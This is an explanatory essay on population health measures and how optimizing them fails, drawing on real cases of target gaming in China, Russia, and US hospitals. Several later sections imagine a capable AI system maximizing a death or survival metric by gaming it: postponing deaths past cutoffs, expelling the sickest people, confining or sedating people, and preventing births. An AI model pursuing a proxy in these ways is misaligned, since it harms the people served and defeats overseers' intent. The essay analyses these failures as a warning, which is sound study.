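# Population Health Measures as Objectives for Powerful Optimizers

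## What health measures count and what it means to optimize one

A population health measure is a single number that summarizes the health or mortality of a population, such as the number of deaths in a year or life expectancy at birth. Governments use these measures to compare countries and regions, track a population over time, and judge which diseases do the most harm. Some measures also directly inform spending decisions. NICE, which advises the English health service on which medicines to pay for, compares the cost of a new drug with the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it adds. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. From April 2026, the standard threshold is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

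Deaths are the easiest thing to count and are still the main evidence for many decisions, but they leave out illness. *Summarizing Population Health* (US Institute of Medicine, 1998) describes two people who die at the same age, one suddenly and the other after years of worsening disability. Any measure based on mortality alone treats the two lives as equal. The report also cites an analysis that ranked 107 categories of disease and injury, once by deaths and once by ill health. Fourteen conditions were in the top half for ill health and the bottom half for deaths. Researchers have therefore spent decades building measures that combine death and illness in different ways.

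### Counts, rates, expectancies and gaps

A count, such as deaths per year, rises with the size of the population, so it is a poor basis for comparing a large country with a small one. A rate adjusts for population size. *Measuring Population Health Outcomes* (Parrish, 2010) defines the crude death rate as the number of deaths in a period divided by the size of the population. Age predicts death so strongly that a country with many old people can have a high crude rate even if its people are healthy for their age. Statisticians correct for this with an age-adjusted rate, which applies a population's death rates at each age to a standard mix of ages.

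Life expectancy does not depend on the population's actual mix of ages. The usual version, period life expectancy, is the average lifespan of an imaginary cohort that experiences a single year's death rates at every age. Plotting the share of the cohort still alive against age gives a curve that falls from 1 to 0, and the area under it is life expectancy at birth.

This survivorship curve is the starting point for Murray, Salomon and Mathers (2000), in *A critical examination of summary measures of population health*, written when all three worked at the World Health Organization (WHO). They divide the diagram into three areas. Area A, under the curve, is life in full health. Area B, also under the curve, is life in ill health. Area C lies above the curve, between it and a vertical line at some ideal age, and it is the life lost against a goal in which everyone reaches that age in full health.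 Two families of measure follow:

health expectancy = A + f(B)

health gap = C + g(B)

A health expectancy measures years lived, weighted by health, so higher is better. Its function f counts a year in ill health as less than a full year. A health gap measures years of healthy life lost relative to an ideal, so lower is better. Its function g converts years in ill health into an equivalent loss, on a scale where 1 is as bad as losing the year to death.

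Suppose the ideal is 90 years in full health, life expectancy is 75 years, and people spend 10 of those 75 years in a state with a quality weight of 0.7. The health expectancy is 65 + 0.7 × 10 = 72 years, and the health gap is 15 + 0.3 × 10 = 18 years. The two add up to 90, so raising health expectancy by a year lowers the health gap by a year. On the diagram, it makes no difference which one we try to improve.

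The choice between a health expectancy and a health gap does matter once statisticians add up gaps over real people, as they usually do. A health expectancy describes the imaginary cohort and does not depend on how many people are alive or how old they are. A health gap is normally reported as a total, such as the number of healthy years a country lost last year, which varies with the size and age of the population. Murray and colleagues point out that totals are practical because the years lost by children under five and by everybody else add up to the whole, as do the years lost to each disease. Health expectancies cannot be split up like that. But a total of losses can shrink either because people have become healthier or because there are fewer people.

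The best-known health gap measure is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, note that the QALY and DALY scales run in opposite directions. A DALY calculation uses a disability weight, where 0 is perfect health and 1 is equivalent to being dead. Analysts therefore speak of QALYs gained and DALYs averted.

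### Three programmes for the same money

The choice of measure can decide who gets treated. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of three equally expensive programmes. The first gives ten 80-year-olds 8 more years each, at quality 0.7. The second gives two newborns 75 more years each, at quality 0.9. The third removes a disability of weight 0.2 from 100 people for 10 years, without changing how long they live.

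| Programme | Deaths averted | Life-years gained | QALYs gained | Life-years gained, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 80-year-olds | 10 | 80 | 56 | 71 |
| Two newborns | 2 | 150 | 135 | 60 |
| 100 people with a disability | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

A ministry that counts deaths averted would help the 80-year-olds, one that counts life-years would help the newborns, and one that counts QALYs would help the people with a disability. (The figure of 200 assumes that removing a disability of weight 0.2 adds 0.2 to a person's quality weight. This is a common shortcut, though Turner and colleagues warn that the two kinds of weight measure different things.) The choices differ even though every column is correct and nobody has cheated. Averting a death only postpones it, and the measures reflect different views on whether the length of the postponement matters and whether relief from disability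 counts.

The last column adds discounting, which counts a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. In HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the British government's standard rate of 3.5% a year has three parts: 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of unforeseen catastrophe, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and get less out of an extra pound. For health, the Treasury drops the third part and uses 1.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise.

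At a continuous discount rate r, a moment t years away counts for e^(−rt) of a moment now, so L years add up to (1 − e^(−rL))/r. Larson (2013) works through this formula in *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time* and gets 8.64 for ten years at 3%. At the same rate, an 80-year-old's 8 years come to 7.1, and a newborn's 75 years come to only 29.8 because the last of those years counts for about a tenth of a year today. Ten 80-year-olds therefore total 71 and two newborns total 60, so discounting puts the 80-year-olds ahead.

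The order flips at a discount rate of about 2.2%, and official rates lie on both sides of that. Turner and colleagues report that national guidelines mostly recommend between 1.5% and 5% for health effects, that 3% is the common choice in global health, and that WHO now asks analysts to show results at both 0% and 3%. In Britain, NICE's normal rate is 3.5%, according to *A systematic review on the appropriate discounting rates for the economic evaluation of gene therapies*, and at that rate the 80-year-olds come out slightly ahead of the newborns in QALYs too, by about 49 to 48. At the Treasury's 1.5%, the newborns are well ahead on both measures. NICE allows the lower rate in special cases, but rarely. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* lists 14 appraisals up to March 2026 whose final guidance mentioned it, and only four met the conditions.

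Discounting also gives a first example of what can go wrong when someone follows a measure too literally. Suppose an agency discounts costs at 3.5% and health at 1.5%. Delaying a programme by a year reduces its cost, in today's terms, by more than it reduces its benefit, so the programme looks about 2% better value. The same is true every year, so an agency that simply maximized health per pound would never start. Economists call this the Keeler-Cretin paradox, and Turner and colleagues note that some think it has little practical significance. That is probably right when a committee decides, since its members would notice that no patients were being treated, but it is much less reassuring when a machine decides using only the ratio.

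### Measuring health and allocating resources

Murray and colleagues warn against confusing the question of whether one population is healthier than another with the question of how to spend a limited budget. They argue that one can reasonably measure health in a particular way and still conclude that resources should not go strictly to maximizing that measure. WHO's framework at the time listed three aims besides the average level of health: smaller health inequalities, a health system that responds to people's legitimate expectations, and fair financing.

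The separation is hard to maintain in practice. The same paper includes cost-effectiveness analysis among the uses of summary measures and acknowledges that even a simple comparison can influence policy. The Institute of Medicine had run into the same difficulty two years earlier. Most participants at its workshop thought the measures were best suited, for the time being, to describing populations, and they disagreed about how large a role the measures should ever have in allocating money. Its committee did not expect any single measure to be appropriate as the sole basis for a decision.

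Murray and colleagues offer a definition for the first, descriptive question. They use the economist John Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, behind which a person chooses between two populations without knowing which member of either she would be. By their definition, population A is healthier than population B if and only if she would rather be one of the existing people in A than one of the existing people in B, with everything except health the same.

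From this they derive five criteria, each of which holds everything else equal. A measure should improve if the death rate falls at any age or if more people recover from illness. It should get worse if more people of a given age have some illness (its prevalence), if more people develop it (its incidence), or if a single person moves into a worse state of health.

Several well-known measures fail at least one of these seemingly undemanding criteria. A health gap that takes local life expectancy as its ideal can grow when death rates fall at every age, for reasons covered in the discussion of the DALY. Disability-free life expectancy fails the last criterion because it sorts people only into disabled and not disabled, so a person's health can get much worse without changing their category. No existing measure was found to meet both the prevalence and the incidence criteria. A measure based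 on new cases misses people who are already paralysed, while one based on existing cases misses a rise in the number now going blind. Schroeder (2012), in *Incidence, prevalence, and hybrid approaches to calculating disability-adjusted life years*, later argued that this is less of a problem for DALYs if future health is not discounted, because the choice between the methods is then in a sense just accounting. With discounting, the choice can change how much of the burden is attributed to each disease over time.

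Murray and colleagues suggest fixing this by calculating the expected years of health remaining at each age, then averaging over everyone alive. This measure would register both existing and new cases, but they note that it would also depend on the population's ages. Young people have more years ahead of them, so a run of births would raise the average without making anyone healthier.

That side effect points to a limit in the definition, which ignores population size. The chooser behind the veil must be one of the people who already exist, and the authors state explicitly that she is not deciding whether to join a population as an extra member. A town of ten thousand and a country of ten million with the same mix of health are therefore equally healthy, and the definition doesn't apply to an empty country because there is nobody she could be. Ignoring size is sensible when comparing France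 with Spain, but it means the definition gives no guidance to anyone who can change how many people there are.

### Optimizers, proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is any person, institution or machine that searches for the actions that most improve a given number, called its objective. Examples include a hospital manager with a waiting-time target, a ministry that spends its budget to avert as many DALYs as possible, and a computer program that does the ministry's planning. In health, the objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot measure fully.

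Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original observation was narrower. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and parallels to all four are easy to find in health.

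The mildest mechanism is statistical. Selecting on an imperfect number also selects for its errors, so the hospital with the lowest death rate out of two hundred is probably good, but it has almost certainly also been lucky. A second mechanism appears at extremes, where relationships that held under ordinary conditions break down. Fewer road deaths normally mean safer roads, but zero road deaths might mean that travel is banned. Third, some actions change the number without changing what it is meant to measure, as when a clerk alters a record. Finally, other people with their own aims adapt to the target once they know about it.

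English health policy in the early 2000s produced many examples of this last kind. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studies a period when the government gave hospitals and other health bodies published targets and threatened managers with dismissal. One target required general practitioners to see patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients then could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. This is gaming, an improvement in the reported number without the improvement it is meant to show. Bevan and Hood add that a ministry that sees a target met often cannot tell whether all is well or whether managers have let unmeasured services decline, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or manipulated the data.

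However, Goodhart's law is a tendency that varies in strength. According to a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, targets backed by sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important that is hard to manipulate, such as hospital waiting times or ambulance response times. Where targets can only be proxies, as in policing, gaming may make such targets ineffective. The 48-hour target was also about waiting, so measuring something close to the goal helps but does not guarantee that a target will work.

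The effects of optimizing a health measure also depend heavily on what the optimizer can change. An optimizer with little power can change reports, such as which cause of death goes on a certificate or which patients appear on a list. This corrupts the statistics but leaves most people's health unchanged. An optimizer with a budget can move money and staff from one group of patients to another. The three programmes show how much the choice of objective can matter at this level, even if nobody falsifies a figure. A still more powerful optimizer can change who lives and who exists, through births, migration, or the risks that a whole society runs. Health officials seldom have that much power, and law and conscience restrain them when they do, so most experience with health targets comes from changes to reports and the reallocation of care.

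Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at the proxy, which makes them especially critical for artificial intelligence. If a capable AI system had only a health objective, nothing in that objective would limit it to reallocating budgets. It could also use its power to change populations, though it would not have to.

### Five tests

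The same five questions apply to any health measure. Each concerns a way the number can improve while things get worse.

1. *Relabelling.* Can the number improve with nobody healthier? If doctors record a heart death as a lung death, the death rate from heart disease falls and the patient is still dead.

2. *Selection.* Can it improve through a change in who is counted? A hospital that turns away its sickest patients will report a lower death rate, whatever becomes of them elsewhere.

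3. *Unmeasured goods.* Does it reward sacrificing what it omits? Health measures leave out most of what people want health for, including liberty, work and company. If locking people indoors adds a week to their lives, a measure of length of life goes up.

4. *Births and replacement.* What follows from it about adding people, preventing them, or replacing one person with another? Here the two families can pull in opposite directions. A total of healthy years lived rises with almost every birth. A total of healthy years lost rises as well, because almost everyone is ill at some time, and so the first total gives an optimizer a reason to create people and the second a reason to prevent them.

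5. *Extinction.* Can it rank an empty world above ours? In a world without people the yearly number of deaths is zero, and so is the yearly total of healthy years lost. For both of those measures zero is the best possible score.

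## Death counts and death rates

A death count is the number of people in a population who die in a given period, usually a year. A death rate divides some or all of those deaths by the number of people, cases or births they could have come from.

| Measure | Deaths counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Crude death rate | All deaths in a year | Everyone in the population |
| Age-standardized death rate | Deaths at each age | People of that age, with the results averaged over a standard mix of ages |
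| Cause-specific death rate | Deaths from one cause | Everyone in the population |
| Case-fatality rate | Deaths from one disease | People diagnosed with it |
| Maternal mortality ratio | Deaths from pregnancy or childbirth | Live births |
| Maternal mortality rate | Deaths from pregnancy or childbirth | Women of childbearing age, usually 15 to 49 |

Japan recorded about 1.6 million deaths in 2024 in a population of roughly 124 million, a crude death rate of 13 per 1,000. Uganda's rate is only about 5 or 6 per 1,000, although life expectancy there is some 15 years shorter, because its population is much younger. The median age is about 17 in Uganda and about 49 in Japan. Uganda's rate cannot stay so low forever. In a population with a constant size and age mix, the crude death rate is 1 divided by life expectancy, so a lasting rate of 5 or 6 per 1,000 would require a life expectancy of well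 over 150 years.

The age-standardized rate removes this effect. Here are two invented countries, compared using a standard population in which 85% of people are under 65:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Crude rate per 1,000 | Standardized rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, poor country | 95% of people, 4 deaths per 1,000 | 5% of people, 60 deaths per 1,000 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Old, rich country | 70% of people, 2 deaths per 1,000 | 30% of people, 40 deaths per 1,000 | 13.4 | 7.7 |

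The rich country is safer at every age, yet its crude rate is about twice as high.

The case-fatality rate depends on how many cases doctors find. Testing people with mild symptoms adds survivors to the denominator, so the rate falls even if treatment is no better. Officials can also lower the rate by recording fewer deaths. In May 2020 Russia's deputy prime minister announced that COVID-19 was 7.4 times less lethal in Russia than on average worldwide. Yapparova interviewed pathologists for *Permission to die*, an investigation for the news site Meduza. They said the Health Ministry had instructed them to attribute the deaths of coronavirus patients to other causes.

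The two maternal measures have similar names, but one can change while the other stays the same, because the rate equals the ratio multiplied by the number of births per woman. Suppose a million women of childbearing age have 100,000 births a year, and 300 of the women die. The ratio is 300 per 100,000 births and the rate is 30 per 100,000 women. If contraception halves the number of births and each birth is as dangerous as before, 150 women die instead of 300, so the rate falls to 15 while the ratio stays at 300.

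The ratio can improve while more women die. If 10,000 births are added to the original 100,000, all among healthy women whose risk is only 100 per 100,000, ten more women die but the ratio drops from 300 to about 282. An optimizer given only the ratio as its objective would therefore have a reason to withhold contraception from the healthiest women. If it were given the rate instead, it would have a reason to prevent births, whether or not the women wanted children.

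### China's death ceilings

In early 2004, after a series of well-publicized accidents, China's central government gave each province annual "death ceilings". *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) describes separate ceilings for several industries, for fires, for road deaths, for accidents that killed three or more people, and for all accidental deaths together. The national goal for the first year was a 2.5% reduction in deaths. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the figures alongside the ceilings.

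Exceeding a ceiling could block an official's promotion. From 2005, some provinces passed this pressure down to city officials through rules known as "no safety, no promotion", and 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had such rules by mid-2015.

Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. To check whether the reports were honest, Fisman and Wang divided each province's year-end death count by its ceiling. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they cannot control the exact number of accidents, so about as many provinces should finish just above their ceiling as just below it. Instead, the number of provinces drops abruptly at the ceiling in every category of death. The drop is smallest for fires and for severe accidents, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

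The timing also points to manipulation. When Fisman and Wang repeated the test on deaths through September, they found no such break around three-quarters of the annual ceiling, except in coal mining. For the other categories, the break appeared only in the last three months of the year, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling.

Some of this may have happened without anybody falsifying a document. Fisman and Wang cite a 2007 report in the newspaper *Southern Weekly* that a death counted as a road death only if the victim died within seven days of the crash, and that later deaths were recorded as natural. A province close to its ceiling in December therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day, but the ceiling gave it no reason to keep them alive longer.

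Other records suggest that the official figures were far too low. *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China* cites a study in which police figures for road deaths were about 50% below those from health departments. A constant undercount would leave the trend intact, so this gap alone does not show that the improvement was false. *Neglected increases in rural road traffic mortality in China* casts more doubt on the improvement, because it uses health data based on death certificates and reports that rural road traffic mortality rose between 2005 and 2010.

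Fisman and Wang cannot rule out that the ceilings made people safer, because they had no reliable data on safety spending or industrial output. Provinces might have reduced accidents substantially and then manipulated only the last few deaths to get below the ceiling. The evidence on local promotion rules is also ambiguous. The rules were associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, from a base of 19%, but the association is statistically weak. Among provinces that met their ceilings, the distribution of results was nearly the same with and without the rules.

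The test worked because officials tended to stop removing deaths from the count once it was below the ceiling. They may have had good reason to, since a very low figure could attract auditors, and this year's deaths strongly predicted next year's ceiling. An optimizer that gained from every death removed would have no reason to stop just below the ceiling, so the same test would probably miss it.

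### Russia's mortality targets

Russia set targets for particular causes of death. In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin signed decrees that, among much else, told officials to reduce deaths from circulatory disease, cancer, tuberculosis and road crashes. Vishnevsky, Andreev and Timonin (2017), in *Mortality from cardiovascular diseases and life expectancy in Russia*, compared the number of deaths in 2012 and 2014:

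| | Circulatory disease | All other causes | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | −10.9% | +10.2% | −1.5% |
| Tula region | −30.1% | +31.2% | −4.8% |
| Belgorod region | −20.8% | +45.2% | 0.0% |
| Rostov region | −31.4% | +52.7% | +0.2% |

In Rostov, almost exactly as many people died as before, but far fewer deaths were recorded as caused by heart disease and strokes. Meduza's *Researchers find that health officials may be fudging paperwork* describes a similar pattern in seven regions with the steepest falls in recorded circulatory deaths. Deaths attributed there to a group of other causes, including mental disorders and diseases of the nervous system, nearly doubled.

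One convenient alternative was "senility", which essentially means that the doctor did not establish a cause. Among people who died at 80 or over, the share with this diagnosis rose from 11.8% to 18.7% in two years, while the share attributed to circulatory disease fell from 72.3% to 61.2%. This had a precedent in 1989, when the Soviet health ministry was trying to reduce cardiovascular mortality and told doctors to certify senility for many people over 80 who died outside hospital. The number of deaths attributed to senility soon rose.

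Russian cause-of-death coding was erratic long before the decrees, so these figures may not be the plain gaming they appear to be. Since 1999, the medical worker who certifies a death has also chosen its code, without a central computer system to help. *Identifying potential differences in cause-of-death coding practices across Russian regions* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2016) examined 70 causes of death in 52 regions from 2002 to 2012. Senility accounted for almost no deaths in four regions and 8.8% in Voronezh. Some regional figures also changed suddenly, in different years and sometimes in opposite directions. A sudden change in a single region is therefore weak evidence that officials were chasing a target.

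The timing across regions is harder to explain as noise. *Mortality from unspecified causes of death in Russia* (Yumaguzin and Vinnik, 2025) examined three regions where circulatory disease had accounted for about 55–60% of male mortality. In Belgorod and Karachay-Cherkessia, this share fell quickly after the 2012 decrees while the share attributed to senility rose. In Chechnya, the same shift began only after a second set of decrees in 2018.

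Some of the change may still have corrected an old error, since Vishnevsky and his co-authors think it very likely that doctors used to overdiagnose circulatory disease. Danilova and colleagues describe a check of 148 death certificates from the Tula region, in which recoding cut the circulatory share from 66.2% to 56.8%, or by about a seventh. The official number of circulatory deaths there then fell by 30% in two years. If that small sample was typical, correcting the error accounts for around half of the fall. According to Yumaguzin and Vinnik, Tula also had one of the lowest shares of vague diagnoses in the country, so its doctors were not simply relabelling heart deaths as senility.

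The targets probably changed how some regions recorded deaths, but nobody can say how much of the fall in recorded circulatory deaths was real. The total number of deaths, which is much harder to manipulate by changing a diagnosis, barely changed.

### Hospital death rates

Hospitals treat patients with different risks, so comparing their raw death rates is unfair. Analysts instead use the recorded ages, diagnoses and other characteristics of a hospital's patients to estimate how many deaths to expect. They divide the actual number of deaths by this estimate and multiply by 100, so a score above 100 means more deaths than expected.

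A well-known English version, the hospital standardized mortality ratio, also adjusts for palliative care, which aims to comfort people with incurable illness. Without that adjustment, a hospital with a hospice ward could look dangerous. But the hospital itself records which patients are palliative. Suppose a hospital has 50 deaths where the model expects 40, so its score is 125. Staff then record 15 of the patients as palliative, which raises each one's estimated chance of dying from 20% to 80%. The expected number of deaths rises by 9 to 49, and the score drops to 102, although the number of actual deaths is still 50.

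In the late 2000s, several English hospitals' scores improved after they began coding many more patients as palliative. Some palliative patients had probably gone unrecorded before, so the increase was not necessarily dishonest. The official indicator that England introduced in 2011 does not adjust for palliative coding. It also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital cannot improve its score just by discharging patients a few days before they die.

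Any fixed window still has a cutoff after which outcomes don't count, whether it is 30 days or the one year used to measure survival at transplant centres. Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare?* (2018), an opinion piece without references, says that hospitals facing a 30-day readmission target delayed readmissions until day 31.

A hospital can also change which patients it treats. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on deaths after coronary bypass surgery. Supporters hoped patients would choose better surgeons and surgeons would improve. Sceptics feared surgeons would turn away the sickest patients, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains.

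*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found both effects among patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, which is a real benefit. But providers also selected their patients. Hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

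The study could detect this harm because it followed everyone at risk of heart surgery, including those who never had an operation. A death rate among surgical patients leaves out patients whom surgeons declined to operate on. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced welfare "at least in the short run", which leaves open whether better risk adjustment and more experience could have reversed the result.

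### A strong optimizer with a fixed population

Chinese officials, Russian doctors and American surgeons had limited power and cared about other things too. Suppose instead that a capable AI system ran a country's services with one of these death measures as its only objective. Suppose too that it could not affect births or end humanity, either of which could eventually bring the death count to zero. It would probably do a lot of good at first, since vaccines and safer roads prevent deaths. But it would have no reason to limit itself to methods we approve of.

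If an optimizer were scored on deaths in a single calendar year, postponing a death from 31 December to 1 January would count as much as saving a child who went on to live to 90. The optimizer would gain from treatments that kept people alive until the new year and killed them soon afterwards. Scoring it every year would remove much of this incentive, because postponed deaths would appear in a later count, but the incentive would remain at the end of the final year scored.

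An optimizer could lower the death rate from one cause by having people die of another cause first, which would be worse than altering death certificates. For example, someone killed by something else at 70 cannot die of heart disease at 80. Statisticians call these competing risks. Because of them, the heart-disease death rate can fall when people die younger, even if every death is recorded correctly. The optimizer could not lower the death rate from all causes this way.

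Selection would be easy for an optimizer that controlled who belonged to the population. Yapparova describes how the Russian region of Nizhny Novgorod left Sarov, a closed city of nuclear scientists, out of its coronavirus statistics, and so did not count the city's first reported death. Moving people across a border would have a similar effect. In the old, rich country above, sending away half the people aged 65 and over would cut the crude death rate from 13.4 to 8.7 per 1,000 without changing anyone's risk.

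Sending people away would not change an age-standardized rate if they were typical of their age. The rate would fall if the optimizer chose the sickest people at every age. If the sickest 5% of each age group accounted for half of its deaths, removing them would cut the standardized rate by almost half. The best protection is to count deaths from any cause among a fixed list of named people, wherever they go.

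Even a perfect death count measures only whether people are alive. In China's figures, road crashes caused nearly 80% of the accidental deaths covered by the ceilings, so the quickest way to meet the overall ceiling would have been to close the roads. An optimizer minimizing deaths from all causes would have to account for deaths from isolation and inactivity, so it might provide exercise and company, but only enough to keep people alive. It would lock up a million people if that prevented one death on balance, because the count leaves out what the other 999,999 would lose.

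An optimizer that minimizes deaths might not need to keep people awake. Doctors can already keep some permanently unconscious patients alive for years, and these patients count the same as healthy people in a death count. With enough machines and good enough medicine, sedating people and maintaining their bodies could become safer than letting them walk around. Defining life to require brain activity would rule out some cases, but a sedated brain is still active, and the optimizer could keep it that way.

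## Survival rates, life expectancy and healthy life expectancy

A survival rate is the share of a group still alive after a fixed time, such as five years after a cancer diagnosis or one year after a transplant. It is the height of the survivorship curve at one point, while life expectancy is the area under the whole curve. Healthy life expectancy is the same area with years of ill health removed or given less weight. Each measure captures more about a person's life than the one before it, but an optimizer can raise any of the three without helping anyone.

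### Survival to a fixed date

Measured survival after diagnosis depends on how early the disease is diagnosed. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever doctors do. If he is diagnosed at 67 after seeing a doctor about symptoms, he survives for three years and lowers the five-year survival rate. If a screening test finds the same cancer at 60, he survives for ten years and raises the rate. Screening doesn't lengthen his life, but he spends seven more years as a cancer patient. Epidemiologists call this distortion of survival rates lead-time bias.

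Screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused symptoms. If 400 of 1,000 patients with dangerous cancers are alive after five years, survival is 40%. If screening adds 2,000 people with harmless tumours, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 80%, although the same 600 people die. An optimizer rewarded for five-year survival would therefore test everybody as early and as often as possible, whether or not treatment helped. Good trials avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening, then comparing deaths among everyone in each group from that day on.

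Survival after a transplant is counted from a definite date, so lead time is not an issue, but the date at which counting stops can be. In 2007 the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) set standards under which a transplant programme could face an audit, and eventually lose its Medicare payments, if one-year survival fell too far below the expected rate. ProPublica investigated the effect of these standards at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. Surgeons there transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients died within a year. The survival rate was therefore 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. With so few patients, one more death would have lowered the rate to 81.6%.

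The patient likely to be the seventh death was Darryl Young, a 61-year-old who never woke up after his transplant in September 2018. In a recording of a staff meeting the following April, the programme's director said they needed to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next national report. He also cautioned staff against offering the family palliative care until September, a year after the transplant. At a later meeting he called the approach unethical but defended it, arguing that the programme could not save anyone if it shut down. A surgeon recalled an earlier lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died that day. The hospital said that selected excerpts, taken out of context, could distort what the speakers meant.

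CMS inspected the hospital after the story appeared. According to ProPublica, inspectors found that the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy" by repeatedly failing to fix known problems. Three heart patients suffered brain damage within seven months, apparently from similar causes, and inspectors found no sign that staff had acted on the hospital's own recommendations about monitoring blood pressure. They also found no evidence that doctors had told one patient's family how poor his prognosis was. That patient's details match Young's. The hospital disputed some of the findings, and regulators lifted the "immediate jeopardy" designation after the hospital changed its policies.

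The reported findings concern safety and disclosure, and CMS did not conclude that anyone had manipulated the survival rate. But the findings suggest that the low one-year survival rate reflected real faults in the programme, yet the team focused part of its effort on the date of one man's death. An optimizer that minimizes deaths has a reason to keep unconscious people alive indefinitely, while one that maximizes one-year survival has that reason only until the year is over.

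### Life expectancy from a life table

Life expectancy has no such end date, because it adds up survival at every age. The imaginary cohort usually starts with 100,000 newborns, and statisticians apply a single year's probability of dying at each age to those still alive. The table below condenses *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) into 20-year steps, with the years lived calculated from its five-year figures.

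| Age | Alive at start | Die in this age group | Years lived in this age group | Average years left at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 100,000 | 1,050 | 1,985,000 | 79.0 |
| 20–39 | 98,950 | 2,522 | 1,958,000 | 59.7 |
| 40–59 | 96,428 | 7,833 | 1,866,000 | 41.0 |
| 60–79 | 88,595 | 29,598 | 1,531,000 | 23.6 |
| 80 and over | 58,997 | 58,997 | 556,000 | 9.4 |

Someone who survives a whole 20-year step adds 20 years to the fourth column, and someone who dies partway through adds the years they lived in that step. The column totals 7,896,000 years, or 79.0 for each newborn. The last two rows total 2,087,000 years, or 23.6 for each of the 88,595 people who reach 60.

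This cohort is hypothetical. A girl born in 2024 will turn 60 in 2084 and face that year's death rates, which will probably be lower than in 2024. Cohort life expectancy tries to account for such changes by following people born in a given year and projecting their future death rates. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) finds that for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the cohort figure is about 8 to 10 years higher than the period figure.

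A brief disaster can lower period life expectancy by far more than it shortens the average person's life. Heuveline (2023), in *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks*, warns that period life expectancy can't be read as usual, as the expected age at death of an average newborn, during a war or a pandemic. Suppose an epidemic raises every US death rate by 10% for one year. Period life expectancy falls by about 1.1 years because the calculation applies that year's death rates to a hypothetical cohort's whole life, while real people face them for only one year. If the epidemic kills an extra 0.9 people per 1,000 and each of them loses 12 years, the average loss across the population is about four days.

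Life expectancy also magnifies brief delays in death. If doctors could postpone all the deaths in the last five weeks of a year until January, that year would have about a tenth fewer deaths and its life expectancy would rise by more than a year, even though the patients would gain only a few weeks.

### How much a death counts at each age

A small fall in the probability of dying at age x changes life expectancy at birth by roughly

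gain ≈ share surviving to x × years left at x × fall in the probability

Only people who reach age x can benefit, and the formula counts each person saved as gaining the average remaining life for that age. This often overstates the gain, since people close to death tend to be sicker than average. With the US figures, cutting the risk of death at a given age by 1 in 1,000 adds 29 days to life expectancy at birth if the cut is at age 0, 22 days at age 20, 14 at age 40, 8 at age 60 and 2 at age 80.

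Unlike the effect of changing a rate, the effect of saving one person also depends on how many people are the same age. Suppose a country has 20,000 people aged 30 but only 10,000 aged 29, because births once fell suddenly. Saving one 29-year-old lowers the death rate at 29 by twice as much as saving one 30-year-old lowers the rate at 30, and so adds about twice as much to life expectancy. An optimizer would spend its budget according to this weighting, even though nobody chose it for ethical reasons.

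Because deaths in the first year affect life expectancy so much, the most effective records to falsify are those made around birth. Recording a baby who died soon after birth as a stillbirth raises life expectancy by removing the baby from the life table. When Russian doctors changed the cause of a death, life expectancy stayed the same because the patient's age at death did not change. About 5.5 of every 1,000 American infants die before their first birthday. If hospitals recorded 3 of those 5.5 deaths as stillbirths, and infants who survive live 79 more years, life expectancy would rise by 0.003 × 79, or about 0.24 years, even though nobody lived longer. That is two-fifths of the 0.6 years that the United States gained between 2023 and 2024.

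### The dispute over Cuba's infant deaths

Some economists believe that Cuban doctors have done this. In *Cuban infant mortality and longevity* (2018), Berdine, Geloso and Powell write that Cuban physicians have health targets and face penalties for missing them. Their main evidence comes from work by Gonzalez (2015) on late fetal deaths (deaths before birth of fetuses weighing at least 500 grams) and early neonatal deaths (deaths of babies in their first week). The two share many causes, so the ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths should stay within limits. In *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) put it between 1.04 and 3.03 in their European comparison countries, with a median of 1.80, while Cuba's ratio was about 6.

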